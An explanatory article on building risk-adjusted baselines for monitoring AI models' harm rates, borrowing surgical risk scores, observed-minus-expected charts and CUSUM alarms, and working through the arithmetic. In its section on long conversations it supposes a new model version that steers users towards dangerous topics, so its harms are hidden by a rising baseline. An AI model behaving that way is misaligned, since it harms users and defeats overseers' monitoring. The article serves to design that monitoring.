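# Predicting the harm expected from each AI request, as a baseline for monitoring harm rates

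## Why a count of harmful outputs needs an expected value

Risk adjustment is a statistical method for judging performance when some cases are riskier than others. It compares the number of bad outcomes that occurred with the number expected given the risk of each case. In heart surgery, the classic use, a surgical team uses a risk score to estimate each patient's probability of death before operating. The sum of those probabilities is the expected number of deaths.

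AI developers face the same problem. A company that runs a chatbot can count the answers that break its rules. But if the count rises, the company can't tell from the count alone whether the model got worse or people began asking for riskier things.

Hospital death rates show how much the expected value can matter. *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance* estimated each hospital's expected death rate for hip fracture patients from the patients' characteristics. Expected 30-day mortality ranged from 3.8% to 11.1%, so a hospital where 8% of these patients die within 30 days could be doing badly or rather well. Without the adjustment, more hospitals stood out for high mortality, probably in part because of the patients they treated.

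For AI models the spread can be far wider. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in March 2026, broke the rule against harassment in 21% of its answers to a set of deliberately difficult prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports 63.4 such answers per 100,000 in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, a rate about 330 times lower. OpenAI warns in its safety report on the model that error rates on the difficult prompts do not represent average traffic.

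Ordinary use also shifts, though less dramatically. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from two successive periods of ChatGPT use, with the same test set-up, and the rate in some categories differed by a factor of up to about 2.5. Weekly rates for a single model typically varied more over its time in service than rates varied between models. The company was also changing its system instructions in those weeks, so users were not the only cause.

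### One model, two mixes of requests

Suppose a chatbot receives two types of request. Ordinary ones, about recipes or spreadsheets, lead to 5 harmful outputs per 100,000. Sensitive ones, about self-harm or a hated neighbour, lead to 200 per 100,000. In a normal month 5% of requests are sensitive, so 100,000 requests yield on average

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 200 = 4.75 + 10 = 14.75 harmful outputs.

Then something in the news doubles the sensitive share to 10%:

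0.90 × 5 + 0.10 × 200 = 4.5 + 20 = 24.5 harmful outputs.

The rate has risen by two thirds, but the model has not changed. It gives harmful answers to each type of request as often as before.

The remedy is a yardstick that moves with the requests. Give every ordinary request a probability of 0.00005 and every sensitive one 0.002, add them up, and the total is the expected count, E. Subtract it from the observed count, O, and what remains is O−E. Here are three months, per 100,000 requests:

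| Sensitive share | Model's harm rates | O | E | O−E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | normal | 14.75 | 14.75 | 0 |
| 10% | normal | 24.5 | 24.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.66 times normal | 24.5 | 14.75 | +9.75 |

A developer who watches only the count cannot tell whether 24.5 harmful outputs came from a model that has not got worse but has riskier users, or from a worse model with the usual users. The count can also stay the same when the model gets worse, as it would if the sensitive share fell from 10% back to 5% just as the model got 1.66 times worse.

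Real counts are whole numbers that vary around these averages, by about 4 either way when the average is 14.75. A single month at +5 is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change. Analysts use charts such as the CUSUM, a running total of evidence for a change, to tell a lasting change from luck.

Dividing by usage isn't enough, because every figure in the example is already per 100,000 requests and the rate still jumps. Public databases of AI incidents lack even that adjustment. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw incident counts mix up how readily people report, how widely they use the systems, and how often use leads to harm, as does *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues). The first paper proposes separate estimates of harm and exposure, and its worked case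 defines exposure narrowly, as conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This removes much of the problem, but some conversations in that group are still riskier than others, and a developer with dozens of rules and millions of users cannot define a separate group for every kind of request. Estimating a probability of harm for each request accounts for these differences in risk without requiring separate groups.

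### The terms, with numbers

A request is everything the AI model receives before it writes an answer: the latest message, the earlier conversation and any system instructions from the company running the service. Many requests are short. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. About 67% had two user messages or fewer.

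A harmful output is an answer that a grader, either a person or an AI model, uses a fixed procedure to label as breaking a stated rule. Graders can disagree considerably. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,050 answers to two people, who marked 103 (9.8%) and 161 (15.3%) of them as harmful. A developer who switches graders halfway through a chart can therefore make the measured harm rate fall or rise even if the answers are no more or less harmful than before.

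Case mix is the share of requests at each level of risk in a given period. For example, 5% of requests might be sensitive one month and 10% the next. A risk model is the formula or trained predictor that assigns each request a probability of a harmful output, such as the 0.00005 and 0.002 above. Those probabilities describe a reference model, the version of the AI system whose harm rates define normal performance.

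The adjustment can only correct for factors the risk model has information about. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a guide for researchers who study joint replacements, cautions that hospitals seldom know or record every factor that matters, so some distortion usually remains. In the two-type example, suppose the risk model recognises only half of the sensitive requests. The other half is counted among the ordinary requests and raises that group's normal rate from 5 to 10 per 100,000. When the sensitive share doubles, this weaker risk model expects 5,000 × 0.002 + 95,000 × 0.0001 = 19.5 harmful outputs. The true average is 24.5, so O−E averages +5 even though the AI model has not changed, which is about half of the false alarm that would occur without any adjustment.

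*Developing clinical prediction models* advises assessing a risk model on both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks harmful cases above safe ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the full two-type risk model scores 0.81 when 5% of requests are sensitive. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 200 of every 100,000 requests with a predicted probability of 0.002 should end in a harmful output.

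Doubling every probability in the risk model leaves the ranking unchanged and discrimination at 0.81, but it raises the expected count from the correct 14.75 to 29.5. A normal model would then appear to produce half as many harmful outputs as expected. A baseline therefore needs good calibration as well as good ranking, but AI research often reports only ranking. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that a change in the kinds of prompt arriving can spoil calibration while leaving the ranking intact.

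Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. For a sensitive request, which has a 0.002 probability of a harmful output, the odds are 0.002 / 0.998, or 1 to 499. At rates this low, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so doubling the odds raises harmful outputs from 200 to 399 per 100,000. At higher rates they differ more. Doubling a probability of 0.6 gives an impossible 1.2, whereas doubling the odds gives a probability of 0.75. Monitoring methods therefore usually express a change in performance as an odds ratio, R, the factor by which the odds of a bad outcome are multiplied.

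### Looking harmful, answering harmfully, doing harm

The probability that a particular model answers a prompt harmfully depends on both the prompt and the model. An off-the-shelf classifier that flags dangerous prompts measures only how harmful the prompt looks, so its score is not that probability.

Mishra and colleagues gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models, and an AI grader labelled the 41,944 usable answers. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 509 of the 6,000 (8.5%) led at least one model to give a harmful answer, and just 18 led all seven to do so. The prompt and answer labels agreed for 50.46% of prompt-answer pairs, about what a coin toss would give.

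That last figure overstates the case somewhat. More than four fifths of the malicious labels came from two datasets that mark prompt injections, which are attempts to override a system's instructions and need not ask for anything harmful. But the differences between models do not depend on those labels. On the same prompts, the share of harmful answers ranged from 1.5% for one Qwen model to 6.2% for one Gemma model, so a score computed from the prompt alone could not be accurate for both.

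The probability also has to allow for chance within a single model, because language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same request differently each time. A probability of 0.002 means one harmful answer in 500 attempts on average, and a probability of 0.00005 means one in 20,000. Because measuring such small probabilities by plain repetition takes so many attempts, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) looks for ways to estimate them with less computation.

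Expected harm is a further step. It multiplies the probability of each kind of harmful output by a severity and sums over the kinds:

expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

Suppose a request has a 0.0001 chance of producing a harassing answer, with severity 1, and a 0.00001 chance of producing an answer that assists self-harm, with severity 50. Its expected harm is 0.0001 + 0.0005 = 0.0006. The answer that assists self-harm is ten times less likely than the harassing one but accounts for five sixths of the expected harm.

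In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests should measure risk as severity times likelihood. As an illustration, they estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized service in a year. They start with 3.6 million queries a year and multiply by the 1% that resemble the test, a 0.6% failure rate, a 0.2% chance of legal action, and damages of about $31,600. The result is roughly $14,000, but every factor is a rough guess, and they present only the order of magnitude.

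The term "expected harm" has no settled meaning. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) weights severity by the chance that someone carries out the threat in the real world after the AI answers.

For monitoring, the plain probability of harm is a better starting point than a severity-weighted score. A developer can count a grader's yes-or-no labels and compare the total with the sum of the probabilities, while severity weights add another source of disagreement. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguished levels of severity and only 14 gave a principled reason for the levels. A developer can track observed minus expected harms (O−E) separately for each rule and debate the weights later.

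### Only what comes before the answer

Throughout the method, the baseline may use what is known before the answer but must not use anything the monitored model produces.

A baseline that reads the model's answers can hide an increase in harm. Suppose the model in the example becomes twice as harmful while the sensitive share stays at 5%, so that O averages 29.5. If the baseline doesn't use the answers, E stays at 14.75, and the gap of +14.75 reveals the decline. But a baseline that reads the answers will give the harmful ones high probabilities, so E also rises towards 29.5 and O−E stays near zero.

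*Adjustment for Social Risk Factors in a Measure of Clinician Quality* applies the same rule in health care. Its quality measure adjusts for the chronic conditions patients have at the start of the measurement period, but not for changes in their condition during it, so clinicians who treat diabetes well get credit for doing so.

The prediction can use the text of the message, the system instructions and a guard model's verdict on the request (a guard model is a classifier trained to flag unsafe prompts or answers). It can't use the answer, the model's reasoning, its tool calls or whether it refused, so a classifier that reads answers is suitable for blocking them but not for setting a baseline. Leaving this information out deliberately gives up a lot of accuracy. When Mishra and colleagues trained a guard model on prompts with their answers, it scored 0.885 out of 1 at picking out harmful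 cases. With the answer withheld it scored 0.052, barely above the 0.036 that guessing would score. The comparison is harsh because they had not trained it to work from prompts alone, but a drop is to be expected.

The rule also forbids quietly refitting the risk model on the monitored model's latest results, because each refit would make the most recent decline part of the baseline.

Long conversations can distort the baseline. By a user's fifth message, the request contains four earlier answers, which are known beforehand but were written by the monitored model. If a new version tends to steer people towards dangerous topics, its later requests will look riskier, and the baseline will rise and mask the harm that follows. Leaving the earlier answers out of the risk model helps only partly, since users' messages respond to what they have just read. Scoring only the opening request of each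 conversation would avoid the problem but ignore harm that builds up over many turns. Williams and colleagues avoid much of the problem in their pre-release tests by taking conversations that people held with an older model and having the new model write only the next answer, which isn't possible when charting live traffic.

### The parts and the missing whole

Most of the parts for this kind of monitoring already exist. The risk scores and charts come from medicine, and AI researchers have built prompt classifiers, automated graders and estimates of harm rates in real traffic. Monitors for deployed models also exist, but they tend to serve a different purpose. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) compares a model's average error with a fixed level from normal conditions. The move from 14.75 to 24.5 counts as a deterioration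 by that standard, even though only the requests changed. That is the right alarm for someone who wants to know whether users now meet more harm, but it does not show the developer whether the model caused the increase.

The closest thing to the full method comes from medicine. *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare* (Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker, 2026) proposes tracking the probability that a patient encounter involving AI ends in an adverse outcome of at least a set severity, adjusted for case mix and for how ill the patients are. The paper offers this as a framework for hospitals to try and does not describe one already in use.

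The complete method estimates the probability that each request will lead to a harmful output, adds these probabilities to get an expected count, and continually compares that count with the number of harmful outputs that occur. Searches of preprints and the open web up to December 2026 found no published chart of AI harm rates that uses the complete method, though developers may keep such charts privately. Mengesha and colleagues make the broader claim that no validated methods exist for monitoring AI systems after release.

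## 1989 to 2012: Surgical risk scores and charts of observed minus expected deaths

Nashef, Roques and colleagues (1999) warned in *European system for cardiac operative risk evaluation (EuroSCORE)* that comparing raw death rates can discourage surgeons from operating on high-risk patients, who stand to gain the most from surgery. Prins, De Villiers Jonker and colleagues (2012), in *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, counted at least 19 risk scores for open-heart surgery. The Parsonnet score of 1989 was the first to be widely used. EuroSCORE followed in 1999 and its replacement, EuroSCORE II, in 2012.

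### Building a score

Parsonnet, Dean and Bernstein (1989), in *A Method of Uniform Stratification of Risk*, built a risk score from 3,500 consecutive operations at a single American centre. They tested possible risk factors one at a time and chose 14. Each factor adds points, and a patient's total is the predicted percentage chance of death within 30 days. They wanted a score that any hospital could calculate from its existing records, so they left out a few factors that were not always available or not objective enough.

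Objective risk factors matter because the surgeon under review often supplies the data. Suppose a score added 5 percentage points to a patient's predicted risk of death for being "frail", which is a matter of opinion. A surgeon who rated 100 more patients as frail would raise the expected count by 5 deaths and lower O−E by 5, without treating anyone differently.

The 1989 score still left room for opinion, allowing anything from 10 to 50 points for a patient in a "catastrophic state". In *Limitations of the Parsonnet score for measuring risk stratified mortality* (2000), the Northwest Regional Cardiac Surgery Audit Group fixed that figure at 10 when it scored patients at four English hospitals. It also had an observer with surgical training recheck 101 patients' records. The score changed for 19% of the patients, and the average fell from 7.4 to 5.6. Chance could explain the fall (p = 0.09),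 but if it was real, the hospitals had overstated their expected deaths by about a third.

Hospitals can record different levels of risk without anyone cheating. One of the four hospitals recorded lung disease in 29% of its patients, while the others recorded it in 9% to 13%, because only that hospital routinely measured how well patients could breathe out. AI developers face the same hazard with any risk factor that staff label by hand or that only some teams measure.

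Nashef and colleagues built EuroSCORE from a much broader sample, 13,302 patients from 128 European centres, and kept another 1,497 aside for testing. A panel of surgeons first screened the candidate factors for objectivity, credibility, availability and resistance to falsification. The team then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of death while the other factors are held fixed. They removed the weakest factors one by one and turned the remaining coefficients into whole-number points. Urgent surgery and chronic heart failure predicted death, but the team dropped them as "liable to distortion", leaving seventeen factors.

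Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012) updated the score in *EuroSCORE II*, using data on 22,381 operations from 154 hospitals in 43 countries, collected over 12 weeks in 2010. They fitted the formula on 16,828 patients and tested it on the other 5,553. They made some established factors compulsory and added others only when these clearly improved the fit. They left out brain natriuretic peptide, a blood marker that was a known predictor, because only 7% of the patients had a recorded value.

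The 2012 formula included urgency again, despite the earlier worry about distortion. Recording a planned operation as "urgent" multiplies the predicted odds of death by 1.37. A surgeon who did this for every planned operation would raise the expected number of deaths by roughly a third, so 30% too many deaths would look about average. When a surgeon in the audience brought up the inclusion of operative details, Nashef conceded that all such models are open to gaming, but said that for every comment like that one he had received ten complaints that the old score was unfair to surgeons who do bigger operations.

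The 2012 data also show why the factors should be fitted together. A critical condition before surgery, such as needing a ventilator, multiplied the odds of death by 8.9 when analysed alone, but by only 3.0 when the formula included the other factors. Patients in a critical condition also tend to need emergency surgery and to have weak hearts, so a score that added up the separate effects would count much of the same danger twice.

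### One patient, scored three ways

A hypothetical 72-year-old woman is due for a planned coronary bypass. She takes insulin for diabetes and has had one heart operation before. Her ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main pumping chamber expels with each beat, is a moderately low 40%. Her kidneys are mildly impaired, with a creatinine clearance of 70 ml per minute. She has no other risk factors. The Parsonnet points below come from GPnotebook's *Parsonnet Score*, a reference page for doctors.

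| Factor | Parsonnet points | EuroSCORE points | EuroSCORE II coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 72 | 7 | 3 | 0.3707 |
| Female | 1 | 1 | 0.2196 |
| Diabetes, on insulin | 3 | 0 | 0.3543 |
| Previous heart operation | 5 | 3 | 1.1186 |
| Ejection fraction 40% | 2 | 1 | 0.3151 |
| Creatinine clearance 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.3036 |
| Constant | none | none | −5.3245 |
| Total | 18 | 8 | −2.6426 |
| Predicted chance of death | 18% | 8% | 6.6% |

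For Parsonnet and the original EuroSCORE the total is already the answer, in per cent. EuroSCORE II needs one more step. Its total is the logarithm of the odds, so the odds are e^(−2.6426) = 0.0712 and the probability is 0.0712 / 1.0712 = 0.066. (The age entry is 13 steps of 0.0285, because the formula counts every age up to 60 as one step and adds a step for each year after that.)

Additive and logistic scores combine risks differently. In the original EuroSCORE, a previous heart operation adds 3 percentage points to any patient's risk, while in EuroSCORE II it multiplies the odds of death by 3.06. Under EuroSCORE II, it raises the risk for a 60-year-old man with no other risk factors from 0.5% to 1.5%, and for a patient already at 20% to 43%. Adding points is easy at the bedside, but Prins and colleagues note that the additive score can underestimate the risk when certain factors occur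 together. For that reason, a logistic version of the first EuroSCORE, with the same 17 factors, also came into use.

### Ranking that lasted and calibration that didn't

The woman's predicted risk fell from 18% with the first score to 6.6% with the last, mostly because surgery had become safer and the older scores predicted too many deaths for nearly everyone.

Parsonnet's own test did not check for this. In 1,332 later operations at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center, predicted and observed deaths had a correlation of 0.99 for the additive score and 0.85 for a logistic alternative. But correlation, like discrimination, would stay the same if every prediction were twice as high.

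The table gives the observed and predicted death rates in later patients, along with each score's discrimination.

| Score | Patients | Observed | Predicted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsonnet | North-west England, 1997–99 | 3.5% | 6.9% | 0.74 |
| EuroSCORE, additive | 43 countries, 2010 | 3.9% | 5.8% | 0.79 |
| EuroSCORE, logistic | 43 countries, 2010 | 3.9% | 7.57% | 0.79 |
| EuroSCORE II | Test patients, 2010 | 4.18% | 3.95% | 0.81 |

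The first EuroSCORE ranked patients by risk as well in 2010 as it had in 1995, when its discrimination was 0.79 in the patients used to build it and 0.76 in the test group. But by 2010 it predicted far too many deaths. The observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) is the number of deaths that occurred divided by the number the score predicts, so 1 means average performance. For the logistic form of the score, it had fallen to about a half. Nashef and colleagues attributed the drop to better surgery, since patients in 2010 were older and sicker. Better surgery probably explains most of the drop, though the hospitals had volunteered for the study and may have been better than average.

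An outdated score makes hospitals look better than they are. The English audit group warned that a hospital could lose fewer patients than Parsonnet predicted and still be doing worse than its neighbours. The group therefore multiplied every Parsonnet prediction by 0.51, the O/E ratio for the whole region, and compared each hospital with the result. This adjustment lowers the woman's predicted risk from 18% to about 9%, close to her EuroSCORE result. AI developers can expect the same drift if each new model is safer than the last and the baseline still describes an old one.

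EuroSCORE II doesn't transfer perfectly either. *EuroSCORE or regional system for cardiac operative risk evaluation?* (2013) found that it predicted a death rate of 2.12% where the actual rate was 3.45%. *Prediction of mortality based on the EuroSCORE II model* (2025) found that it predicted too many deaths, with an O/E ratio of 0.82. American scores had failed in Britain well before that. *Predicting operative risk for coronary artery surgery* found that 3.7% of 1,774 British bypass patients died, where a score from the American Society of Thoracic Surgeons predicted 1.1%.

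A score can also be accurate on average but wrong for one kind of case. A Dutch study, *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* (2018), found an O/E ratio of 1.00 in 2,035 planned operations and 1.63 in 261 emergencies. If that hospital began to take more emergencies, its deaths would rise above the expected count even if its surgeons were as good as before. A baseline therefore needs to be checked within groups of cases as well as overall.

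The 1999 EuroSCORE model predicted too many deaths in its lowest-risk group, which is particularly relevant to AI because almost every AI request is low-risk. Of the 4,529 patients in that group, 36 died, or 0.8%, with a 95% range of 0.56% to 1.10%. The model predicted about 58 deaths, or 1.28%, which is above that range. The EuroSCORE paper nonetheless reports very good overlap between observed and expected deaths in all three of its risk groups.

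EuroSCORE II was more accurate for low-risk patients. In the lowest-risk tenth of the patients used to build it, 10 died against 9.7 expected. The highest-risk tenth accounted for 280 of the 605 deaths, so nearly half of the expected count depended on accurate predictions for those patients.

### Adding up the differences, one patient at a time

An O/E ratio for a whole year averages out good and bad spells within it. Two British teams published charts that updated after every operation. Lovegrove, Valencia and colleagues (1997), in *Monitoring the results of cardiac surgery by variable life-adjusted display*, plotted the running difference between expected and actual deaths on a chart usually called the VLAD. Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998), in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, plotted the same difference and added limits.

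Some of these charts rise when patients survive, and others rise when patients die. On a chart of observed minus expected deaths (O−E), a patient with predicted risk p raises the line by 1−p if they die and lowers it by p if they survive. For a patient with a 2% risk, death adds 0.98 and survival subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a 40% risk, death adds 0.60 and survival subtracts 0.40.

If the predicted risks are correct, these steps balance. A patient dies with probability p and survives with probability 1−p, so the average step is

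p × (1−p) − (1−p) × p = 0.

To find how far luck alone can move the line, square each step and average the squares:

p × (1−p)² + (1−p) × p² = p(1−p) × [(1−p) + p] = p(1−p).

That is the variance for one patient. If one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's, their variances add, so the variance of O−E is Σp(1−p), where Σ means the sum over all patients. Its square root is the standard deviation, the typical distance between O−E and zero. Here is the calculation for ten invented patients, two of whom die.

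| Patient | p | Outcome | Step | Running O−E | p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | survived | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 0.02 | survived | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.0196 |
| 3 | 0.05 | survived | −0.05 | −0.08 | 0.0475 |
| 4 | 0.02 | died | +0.98 | +0.90 | 0.0196 |
| 5 | 0.10 | survived | −0.10 | +0.80 | 0.0900 |
| 6 | 0.03 | survived | −0.03 | +0.77 | 0.0291 |
| 7 | 0.30 | died | +0.70 | +1.47 | 0.2100 |
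| 8 | 0.05 | survived | −0.05 | +1.42 | 0.0475 |
| 9 | 0.02 | survived | −0.02 | +1.40 | 0.0196 |
| 10 | 0.40 | survived | −0.40 | +1.00 | 0.2400 |
| Total | 1.00 | 2 deaths | | +1.00 | 0.7328 |

The expected number of deaths (E) is 1 and the observed number (O) is 2, so the O/E ratio is 2. The standard deviation is √0.7328 = 0.86, so O−E is only about 1.2 standard deviations above zero. With these ten risks, two or more patients would die by chance about a quarter of the time.

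If all ten patients had a risk of 0.10, the expected count would still be 1 but the variance would be 0.90. Unequal risks make the total more predictable. Gallivan (1998) pointed out that when risks differ, a method that assumes equal risks overstates how much the number of deaths would vary by chance, which could lead to undue complacency about a surgeon's results.

When the predicted probability that an AI request leads to harm, p, is 0.002 or less, p(1−p) is within 0.2% of p, so the variance of observed minus expected harms (O−E) is almost equal to the expected count. For the chatbot with 14.75 expected harmful outputs a month, the standard deviation is √14.75, or about 3.8. The assumption that outcomes are independent may be harder to defend, since one determined user can send hundreds of similar requests.

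### The trouble with reading a wandering line

Lovegrove and colleagues charted a trainee surgeon's results and found a poor spell followed by marked improvement, which ordinary summary tables would have missed. They also charted 5,000 patients treated from 1992 to 1996. The Parsonnet score predicted that 9% would die, but only 6% did. That is about 150 fewer deaths than expected, a difference of more than seven standard deviations, which is too large to be luck. The score therefore predicted too many deaths for the surgery of the time. As a result, a surgeon whose death rate among such patients rose from 6% to 9% would have a level line on the chart and appear to be performing to standard.

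A second problem is that, even with a perfectly calibrated score, the line has no tendency to return to zero after chance moves it away, because each patient's result is added to a running total. For 1,000 patients with a 5% risk each, the standard deviation of O−E is 6.9. For 4,000, it is 13.8. A line at +12 is therefore worth a look after 1,000 patients but unremarkable after 4,000.

Some hospitals draw limits that widen to allow for this, called rocket tails because of their shape. Woodall, Fogel and Steiner (2015), in *The Monitoring and Improvement of Surgical-Outcome Quality*, object that these limits are slow to react when performance worsens after a good period. Suppose a surgeon has treated 1,000 patients at 5% risk each, with 10 fewer deaths than expected, and then begins to lose twice as many patients as expected. The line would take about 530 more operations, on average, to cross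 a 95% limit. It would take about 310 if the surgeon's earlier deaths had matched the expected number. The limits also don't show how often a chart will give a false alarm over its lifetime, because they describe the spread of the line at one moment and people look at it after every operation.

Poloniecki and colleagues tried to solve the first of these problems by looking only at recent patients. They used data from 3,983 heart operations at St George's Hospital in London, where 277 patients died and the Parsonnet score predicted 376 deaths. They defined the recent period by the number of expected deaths rather than by the number of operations, because 50 high-risk operations can give as much information as 500 low-risk ones. A period with 16 expected deaths gives a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the death rate, which takes 160 operations if the expected death rate is 10%.

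After each operation, they compared the most recent operations, going back far enough to include 16 expected deaths, with all earlier ones. The chart signalled if the difference was significant at the 0.01 level. After 1,338 operations, deaths were 39.3% below the number predicted by the Parsonnet score. For the next 313 patients, the score predicted 26.4 deaths, or 16 after adjusting for the hospital's earlier record (26.4 × 0.607). 27 patients died, and the chart signalled at operation 1,651. It signalled only once more, at operation 2,189. Both times it returned inside a looser limit, set at the 0.05 level, within 90 operations.

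Those two signals are hard to interpret. When the team compared whole years, the death rates did not differ significantly after adjustment (p = 0.18). The team also acknowledged that its limits have no formally specified false positive rate, because the test at the 0.01 level is repeated thousands of times. The 277 deaths fill about 17 separate stretches of 16 deaths. If the hospital had tested each stretch after the first just once, the chance of at least one false signal would still have been roughly 15%. Testing after every operation raises that chance by an amount that the method doesn't supply.

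Woodall and colleagues found no theoretically justified rule for when either chart should signal. They recommended showing doctors the O−E line, which is easy to read, and running a CUSUM in the background to decide when to signal. The CUSUM gives each patient a weight based on a likelihood ratio, and its designer can set the average number of patients between false alarms in advance.

### Surgical charts since 2021

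*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) combines the O−E line with a CUSUM. When the CUSUM signals a change in results, a stretch of the O−E line is coloured red if they got worse or green if they got better. The stretch runs from the last time the CUSUM was at zero to the signal. The change in O−E over a red stretch estimates how many bad outcomes the surgeon could have avoided, and the change over a green stretch estimates how many the surgeon did avoid.

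They tried it on 10,974 operations by 45 surgeons in Lyon, France. The outcome was death or another major complication, which occurred in 19.2% of operations. They calculated the probabilities with a separate risk model for each of seven specialties, from cardiac to gynaecological surgery. The EuroSCORE team had instead built a single model for all adult heart surgery. That team accepted that specialised models are better for narrowly defined operations but thought them impractical for complex combinations. A developer with many content rules has the same choice and can fit one risk model per rule or one for all of them.

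One digestive surgeon in Lyon performed 145 operations and finished with a total of −2.5, slightly better than expected. Within that total, the CUSUM showed three periods of improvement and two of decline. The two periods of decline included two and three potentially avoidable events, respectively. Two of the periods of improvement roughly coincided with the surgeon's return from a holiday.

That explanation is doubtful, because five signals in 145 operations is a lot, and someone who looks for a cause after the fact will usually find one. The counts of avoidable events are probably also too high. The chart marks a stretch of operations because its results were unusually bad, so some of the excess is likely to be bad luck.

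The largest comparison comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, which review surgical deaths every quarter using O/E ratios. Chen, Chidi and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Adjusted Cumulative Sum for Early Detection of Hospitals With Excess Perioperative Mortality*, applied a risk-adjusted CUSUM to the same records. The records covered 697,566 patients who had operations other than heart surgery at 104 hospitals from 2011 to 2016, a total of 2,496 hospital quarters.

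| Flag | Hospital quarters flagged | Share of all quarters | Also flagged by O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| High O/E ratio at quarter's end | 274 | 11.0% | 274 |
| At least one CUSUM signal | 830 | 33.3% | 199 |
| More than one CUSUM signal | 311 | 12.5% | 117 |

The CUSUM signals came a median of 49 days before the quarterly report. An earlier analysis of the same programme, *Comparative Effectiveness of Risk-adjusted Cumulative Sum and Periodic Evaluation* (Massarweh, Chen and colleagues, 2021), estimated that surgeons at hospitals flagged by both methods performed a median of 129 more operations between the CUSUM signal and the end of the quarter.

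The CUSUM warned earlier but also raised many more alarms. Of the 830 quarters with at least one signal, 631 did not end with a high O/E ratio. Some of those signals surely reflected real problems that the quarterly average diluted. Others may have been due to chance. In the 2021 study, a median of two deaths within five days triggered a signal at hospitals that only the CUSUM flagged. Requiring a second signal cut the number of flagged quarters to 311 but missed more than half of the quarters with a high O/E ratio.

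When the methods disagreed, the records can't show which was right. Quarterly O/E ratios were the department's existing standard, but chance also affects them. Both studies also used past data, so they show that hospitals could have known sooner, but not whether anyone would have found a cause and prevented deaths.

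## 2000 to 2016: Likelihood-ratio weights for each patient

Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, provided the alarm rule that O−E charts lacked. They scored each patient's outcome by how much better it fits a surgeon who has got worse than one who has not. They then added up the scores in a CUSUM, a chart that E. S. Page had introduced for factories in 1954.

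### From a risk to a score

Take a patient whose risk model gives a probability of death p. The odds of death are p/(1−p). The designer of the chart picks an odds ratio R, the size of change worth detecting, and 2 is a common choice. If performance has worsened by that factor, the patient's odds are Rp/(1−p). Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability:

p′ = Rp / (1 − p + Rp)

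The probability of survival after the change is what remains:

1 − p′ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Rp)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the actual outcome if performance has worsened, divided by its probability if nothing has changed. For a death it is p′/p = R/(1−p+Rp). For a survival it is (1−p′)/(1−p) = 1/(1−p+Rp). Ratios from independent patients multiply, so their logarithms add, and the score W is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

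death: W = log[R / (1 − p + Rp)]

survival: W = −log(1 − p + Rp)

With p = 0.05 and R = 2, the odds of death rise from 1/19 to 2/19, and the probability from 5% to 9.5%. A death is 1.9 times as likely under the worse performance, so it scores log 1.905 = 0.644. A survival is slightly less likely and scores −0.049, so about 13 survivals offset one death.

A patient who survives scores −log(1−p+Rp), which depends only on the patient's risk, p, and is known before the operation. A death raises the score by exactly log R, or 0.693 when R is 2, whatever the patient's risk.

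These formulas assume that the risk model describes normal performance, so the odds ratio is 1 when nothing has changed. Steiner and colleagues also give a general version with a null odds ratio R₀, which replaces the death score with log[(1−p+R₀p)R / ((1−p+Rp)R₀)] and the survival score with log[(1−p+R₀p) / (1−p+Rp)]. A hospital could use this version if it knows that its odds of death are, say, half what an old score predicts.

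### The running total and its limit

The chart starts at X₀ = 0, and after patient t its value is

X_t = max(0, X_(t−1) + W_t).

The chart signals when X_t reaches the control limit h. X_t cannot fall below zero, so a good spell does not build up credit that would hide a surgeon's later decline.

For the ten invented patients scored earlier on the O−E chart, the CUSUM stays at zero through the first three patients, who all survive. The death of the fourth patient, who had a 2% risk, raises it to 0.67. It peaks at 0.98 when the seventh patient dies and ends at 0.57. It never reaches 4.5, the limit used in the heart surgery study, so it would not trigger an investigation.

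Chance alone will eventually push any such chart over its limit, h. *Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Binary Surgical Outcomes* (Steiner, Cook and Farewell, 2001) explains that the usual false positive rate is therefore no help, because it equals 1 over an endless series. Designers instead use the average run length, which is the average number of patients before the chart signals. It should be long while performance is normal and short after a real decline, but raising h lengthens it in both cases.

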